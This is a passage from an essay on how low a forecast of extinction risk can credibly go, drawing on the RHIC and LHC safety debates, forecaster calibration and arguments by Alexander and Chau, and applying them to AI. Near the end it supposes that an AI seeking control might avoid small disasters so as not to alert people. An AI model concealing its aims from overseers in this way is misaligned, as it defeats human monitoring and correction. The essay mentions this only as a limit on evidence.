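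Physicists at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), used a version of the objection against their critics. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes CERN's chief science officer, who said that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, though nobody has ever seen this happen. Another physicist said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson, a legal scholar, answers that the critics had relied on a theory on which this particular machine might make black holes, not on the quantum chance that anything at all might happen. He adds that a defender of tobacco could likewise point out that a cigarette has some chance of turning into dynamite.

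*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for a low bar for taking warnings seriously when the possible disaster is huge. It discusses the objection, called "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming a big enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade a sceptic who rejects those claims, but the superforecasters' 0.38% isn't tiny either.

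### A hundred doomsdays

A rule that no forecast of doom may fall below 1% breaks down when applied to many possible disasters. Extinction can have only one main cause, so the probabilities of extinction through AI, an engineered plague, an asteroid and so on can't add up to more than 100%. A hundred separate causes at 1% each would make extinction certain, and adding another would make the probabilities contradictory. For disasters that can all happen, such as ones that each kill a tenth of humanity, the probabilities can't simply be added, but a hundred independent ones at 1% each still give a 63% chance of at least one.

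A person can easily list a hundred possible causes of extinction, or turn one cause into ten by describing it in more detail. If someone puts the chance of extinction from all causes at 5%, as the median member of the public did when asked for a percentage, a hundred causes can average only 0.05% each, so most of them must be far below 1%.

The formula avoids this problem because the risk of catastrophe, if the forecaster's reasoning is flawed, can still be close to zero. So the chance that a forecaster is wrong can't justify the same minimum for every disaster. A critic who sets a minimum of 1% for AI has to explain why AI should get more than a hundredth of the total.

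### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Physicists have had to defend very low forecasts of doomsday in public, so their safety reports are a good test of when such a forecast can stand. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven near New York, smashed gold nuclei together. Before it started up, some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would attract electrons and be harmless, but a negatively charged one would pull in the nuclei around it, grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and perhaps turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

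Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on this risk that did not depend on theories about strange matter. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, some of which hit it harder than RHIC's beams hit each other. They noted that this does not fully rule out the danger, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be almost at rest and survive.

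They therefore considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift with the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and consume them, probably in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years. If strangelets increase that number by less than half, the chance of making a strangelet in a single RHIC collision must be below one in 10^19. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is below 2 in a billion per year.

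Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow from their upper limit on the risk, 2 in a billion per year. A risk of that size would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. The true risk may be zero, but Kent thinks that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to accept a risk as high as the limit. At that yearly risk, RHIC's planned ten years would mean 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

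The limit also holds only if the 30-step safety argument has no mistakes. Ord's group suggested a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed, which is 1.5 million times the limit. The floor is therefore higher than the limit unless the risk if the argument is flawed is below one in 1.5 million.

Brookhaven's own review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied more on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to last for some time at a very small size, and theory suggests that heavy-ion collisions are a poor way to make one. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepted that the flaws he had found in the limits did not affect these theoretical arguments. But he objected that the review's first version called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the phrase after his criticism, but as he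 understands it, the US government had already relied partly on the first version when it let the experiments go ahead.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published after RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom identified a more basic flaw. The Earth's survival can't show that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if a disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everyone alive would find that their own region had been spared so far. Distant stars are better evidence, since astronomers could survive to see one explode.

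Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around this. They argued that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's estimate that such disasters happen naturally at least a thousand times as often as a collider would cause them, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

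Tegmark and Bostrom's repair may also have been faulty. Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that if disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence that such disasters are rare. The date would matter only if a disaster could sterilise a region before its planets existed. A bubble of "true vacuum", which would spread at the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it, might do that, but a strangelet would not. Kent also noted that on the Brookhaven reviewers' more cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten.

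None of these corrections gave a reason to think that RHIC was dangerous. The chance of a flaw was far higher than the published limits suggested, but the risk if there was a flaw seems to have stayed very small, because the theoretical arguments did not depend on the faulty steps.

### Black holes at CERN

With the LHC, people worried about black holes. Johnson describes how physicists' reasons for thinking the machine safe kept changing.

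| Year | Reason for thinking colliders safe | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | A black hole would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it |
| 2008 | Even a stable black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or astronomers would see the damage to dense stars | An astrophysicist disputed it, and the physicists answered some of his points |

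Johnson thinks this pattern could suggest that the physicists had decided on the answer in advance. John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Four of the report's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. CERN also told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero, a value that Cromwell's rule forbids.

People who have decided on an answer can still find a good argument for it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, arranged their arguments so that each covers the case in which the previous one fails:

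1. Black holes this small should decay at once. Hawking's theory predicts it, and so does a general rule of quantum mechanics, that an object made from ordinary particles can turn back into them unless a conservation law prevents it.
2. If they don't decay, most will carry an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have both survived for billions of years.
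3. If they are stable and somehow lose their charge, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity stops behaving as if space had extra dimensions. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to do serious damage to the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense, burnt-out stars, and astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

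The two ranges overlap, so at least one half of the last argument applies whatever the distance is. The argument about charge is especially useful because a black hole would lose its charge by nearly the same quantum effect that makes it evaporate. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, black holes probably keep their charge, which strengthens the argument. The failure of one argument therefore supports the next, unlike the safeguards against AI in the survival stories, which tend to fail together.

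The gain can be large. In the earlier LHC example, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 meant that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk of disaster if there is one, had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. With only one argument, which has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, the risk if it fails would have to be below 0.003%. With three arguments, each with a 1 in 200 chance of failing even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8 million, so the LHC meets the limit even if disaster would then be certain.

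Ord and colleagues praised the method of Giddings and Mangano's paper but did not trust it that far. Experts had missed a significant flaw for five years in the RHIC case, so Ord's group thought it very bold to put the chance of a flaw much below one in a thousand. They allowed one in ten thousand for the sake of argument, but the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume that. The difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 8 million depends on how much the three arguments have in common, and the same two people made all of them. Kent had warned that limits based on observing stars also rest on theory, so a mistake in the theory can undermine both the theoretical arguments and those limits.

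Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10^-40. According to Johnson, this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. This figure holds only if Mangano's calculation was right. Using error rates from other sciences, Johnson puts the chance of a mistake in the safety assessment at something like 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, though he notes that a mistake would not mean the collider was dangerous.

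### What years of safe running prove

The LHC started up in 2008, and the Earth is still here. That is evidence against a high risk, but it hardly helps rule out a low one. Fifteen safe years would have had a chance of 5% or less only if the risk had been at least 18% per year. They would be almost equally likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10^31 in the visible universe. These numbers would be conclusive evidence of safety if the collisions were alike, but as with strangelets, any black holes made by cosmic rays would move much faster than those made by the collider. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied dense stars, which could stop even the fast black holes.

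Long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than people expect. Kent noticed that the Brookhaven reviewers had set their limits at the level of risk where the Moon would have suffered one disaster on average in its lifetime. At that level, the Moon still had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is no clear evidence against a risk of that size. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years is compatible with a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's ten years.

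A disaster may also take time to become noticeable. In one scenario that Giddings and Mangano consider, a black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. They rule this scenario out because white dwarfs exist. Without that evidence, nobody could be sure that such a black hole wasn't already growing.

Years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence, because each new AI model differs from the last, whereas a collider repeats much the same collision billions of times. A forecast for 2100 is also mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

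### One in a million

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project published an online calculator for deciding how much to worry about AI. The lowest probability it offered for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%, and people complained that they couldn't go lower. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

Scott Alexander answered them on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that to justify that much confidence, a person would have to be able to make a million similar predictions about the next hundred years of technology and get only one wrong. Experiments suggest that few people could do this. On true-or-false questions, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time.

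If the reasoning behind a one-in-a-million forecast of extinction through AI has that 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1% to 3%, the floor is between 0.05% and 0.15%, at least 500 times the forecast. Trivia questions are a poor model for a considered forecast, but a forecaster would have to be hundreds of times more reliable than the people in these experiments for the floor to fall to one in a million.

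Alexander also argued that a very low forecast commits people to beliefs about things they haven't considered. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that they could then invent human-level AI this century, that route alone gives a chance of one in ten thousand. In another route he suggested, researchers build AI as clever as a rat and then scale it up. Giving each step a 10% chance makes that route 1% likely. The commenter who said one in a million had to reject both estimates.

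A few days earlier, Alexander had discussed much smaller numbers in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had criticised Bostrom's argument that the future could contain 10^54 years of human life, so that even a tiny chance of protecting it is worth a great deal. He objected that nobody can tell whether the chance of making a difference is 10^-17 or 10^-66. Alexander replied that it is probably not 10^-66. He later found that such figures were thousands of times smaller than the chance, in any given second, of being struck by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist's bomb together while also winning the lottery twice in a row. These numbers describe the chance that one person's efforts will help, not the chance of extinction, but anyone who offers one is making the same claim to near-perfect reasoning.

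### Large systems

Brian Chau defends very low probabilities in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*. He objects to the common feeling that once something bad has happened, an unprecedented and far worse event must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. He argues that probabilities in large systems tend toward zero or one. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Many complicated mathematical systems behave similarly outside a narrow range of conditions. He adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions reached diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

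Chau also replies to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who argued that however large a system is, one person's thinking about it is a small system that can easily go wrong. Nanda is fairly firm in his atheism, for example, but would not put the chance that he would change his mind after long reflection as low as 10^-20. Chau answers that mathematical models and historical patterns come with evidence, so a critic needs contrary evidence or a definite flaw to overturn them. He thinks Nanda's argument suits religious questions better, because evidence about them is so hard to collect.

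Chau is right that nothing guarantees a minimum of 1%. If a hundred mutually exclusive doomsdays each had a 1% chance, one of them would be certain. But his coin example also shows how possible errors in a forecast's assumptions limit how low it can go. The one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 heads assumes that the coins are fair and independent. If there is one chance in a thousand that someone has swapped them all for two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about one in a thousand, a billion times higher.

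His point about large systems can also work against him. If the probability of catastrophe there is nearly always close to zero or close to one, someone who picks the wrong end is off by almost 100 percentage points. The risk if flawed would then be close to 100%, and the floor would be nearly as high as the flaw chance. A sceptic has a better argument if she says that catastrophe would be unlikely even if her reasoning failed.

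A reader of Chau's essay reached a low but not negligible risk by adding up small probabilities for several specific disasters, such as a powerful AI that learns the wrong goal or a deliberate attack. He could not give any of them zero, but he wondered whether he had good reasons for each number or was only reluctant to write zero. If he was only reluctant, his total depends on how many disasters he happened to list.

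### Lotteries, theorems and asteroids

Alexander agrees that some one-in-a-million forecasts are sound. Anyone can write a million predictions of the form "this person will not win the lottery" and get nearly all of them right. He compares this to throwing darts at a target that is one-millionth blue, where even a bad player can be confident of missing the blue.

It is hard to know how much of the target is blue. Alexander gives the example of someone who says that Hillary Clinton has a one in 150 million chance of winning the 2016 election because about 150 million Americans are eligible to be president. The count is correct, but those people are not equally likely to win. A sceptic who says that AI could develop in countless ways, only a few of which kill everyone, makes the same kind of argument unless she can show that those few are no more likely than the others.

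Counting past cases can support a very low forecast when the cases are alike. Alexander puts the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year below one in a million. If there are about 5,000 great theorems that mathematicians have checked as thoroughly, and people have known them for 200 years on average, those theorems have gone a combined million years without a disproof.

For asteroids, counting supports a low forecast of extinction. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. If every such impact killed everyone, the risk would be one in a million per century. Tegmark and Bostrom note that scientists have measured the frequency of impacts directly, without the bias that comes from looking only at a planet that survived.

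Astronomers can still make mistakes, but the count of past impacts limits how far off they are likely to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their estimate of 1 in a million per century is flawed, and that if it is, impacts are ten times as common. The corrected risk is 0.9 × 1 in a million + 0.1 × 10 in a million, or 1.9 in a million per century. Even a large chance of a flaw adds little risk, because the count of past impacts keeps the estimate low in either case. Forecasts of extinction through AI have no such count, so if the reasoning is wrong, the risk could be far higher than the forecast.

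### What would earn a forecast below the floor

A sceptic who wants a lower forecast has to reduce the chance that their reasoning is flawed, the risk if it is flawed, or both. If that risk is 3%, a forecast of 0.1% for extinction through AI by 2100 requires a flaw chance of 3% or less, and a forecast of one in a million requires one in 30,000. Three arguments could bring the flaw chance that low if each had only a 3% chance of failing even when the others had failed. The superforecasters' record on AI supports a flaw chance of 10% to 45%.

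To lower her floor, the sceptic needs an argument she hasn't already counted. Suppose she puts the chance that her reasoning is flawed at 20% and the risk if it is flawed at 2%, which gives a floor of 0.4%. She then remembers that killing everyone is hard, gives that argument a 90% chance of holding even if the rest of her reasoning is wrong, and cuts the chance of a flaw to 2%. But her original estimate of the risk if flawed was low partly because killing everyone is hard. If that argument fails too, the risk might be 20%, so the floor is still 0.4%. The new argument should preferably get stronger when the previous one fails, as Giddings and Mangano's point about charge does. Evidence that faster AI progress also makes AI easier to control would be an argument of this kind, but LEAP's forecasters expected faster progress to raise the risk.

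**Replication.** Ord and colleagues think the most effective way to remove errors is to have other people repeat the work. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did this for colliders. They studied a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy, used an improved method to calculate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and excluded stable charged ones. Repeated checks are much less useful when the people doing them share the same assumptions. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets failed in a test because its designers had missed what the head of the laboratory that built it called "some very simple balance of forces". The mistake had passed four engineering reviews. If each review had independently had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in ten thousand.

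The superforecasters' 0.38% has had no such replication. The forecasters worked from shared arguments, so their agreement resembles that of the four reviews. A better test would put the question, in several formats, to good forecasters who have not seen those arguments. The public's forecasts varied greatly with the format, falling by a factor of 600,000 when the question came with a list of rare events.

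**An opposing team.** Ord's group also recommend splitting the experts into one team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and another that tries to show the danger is real. The teams repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their models. The 2023 adversarial collaboration came close to this, and the sceptics' median barely changed. But the concerned group's median also changed little, and at least one of the groups must be badly wrong, so holding steady through eight weeks of criticism is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

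Opponents also need some distance from the project. Johnson notes that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and that most of the others know them. He suggests that courts compare what scientists say about an experiment's safety with what they say elsewhere. The same check would suit AI companies. A company that tells investors its models will soon do most human work can't also rely on slow progress to show that those models are safe.

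**Smaller disasters.** A theory that predicts rare catastrophes usually also predicts smaller, more common disasters, and Ord and colleagues suggest checking those predictions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that trading estimates of doom is a useful way to start a conversation about AI, but he likes that AIRO's AI forecasters also predict losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe losses of that size, which may tell us something about the larger risks.

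Suppose a sceptic thinks that AI disasters killing at least 1,000 people have a 1% chance each year, and that every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer. A disaster that kills 800 million people then has a chance of about one in a million by 2100. If three disasters of the smaller kind happen within ten years, when her estimate implies an average of 0.1, then either something with a chance of about one in 6,500 has happened or her estimate was wrong. The sizes of the disasters matter as well, because if a tenfold increase in deaths makes them only three times rarer, the same 1% a year implies about a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people by 2100, a thousand times higher.

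This check works best for asteroids, because large and small ones obey the same physics. An AI takeover might not be a bigger version of an ordinary accident, since an AI trying to gain control could avoid causing small disasters that would alert people. Many AI accidents would be evidence against a very low forecast, but a decade without them would support it only if dangerous AI causes visible harm before it causes a catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 study believed that it would, and a sceptic who cites years without accidents as evidence has to defend that belief separately.
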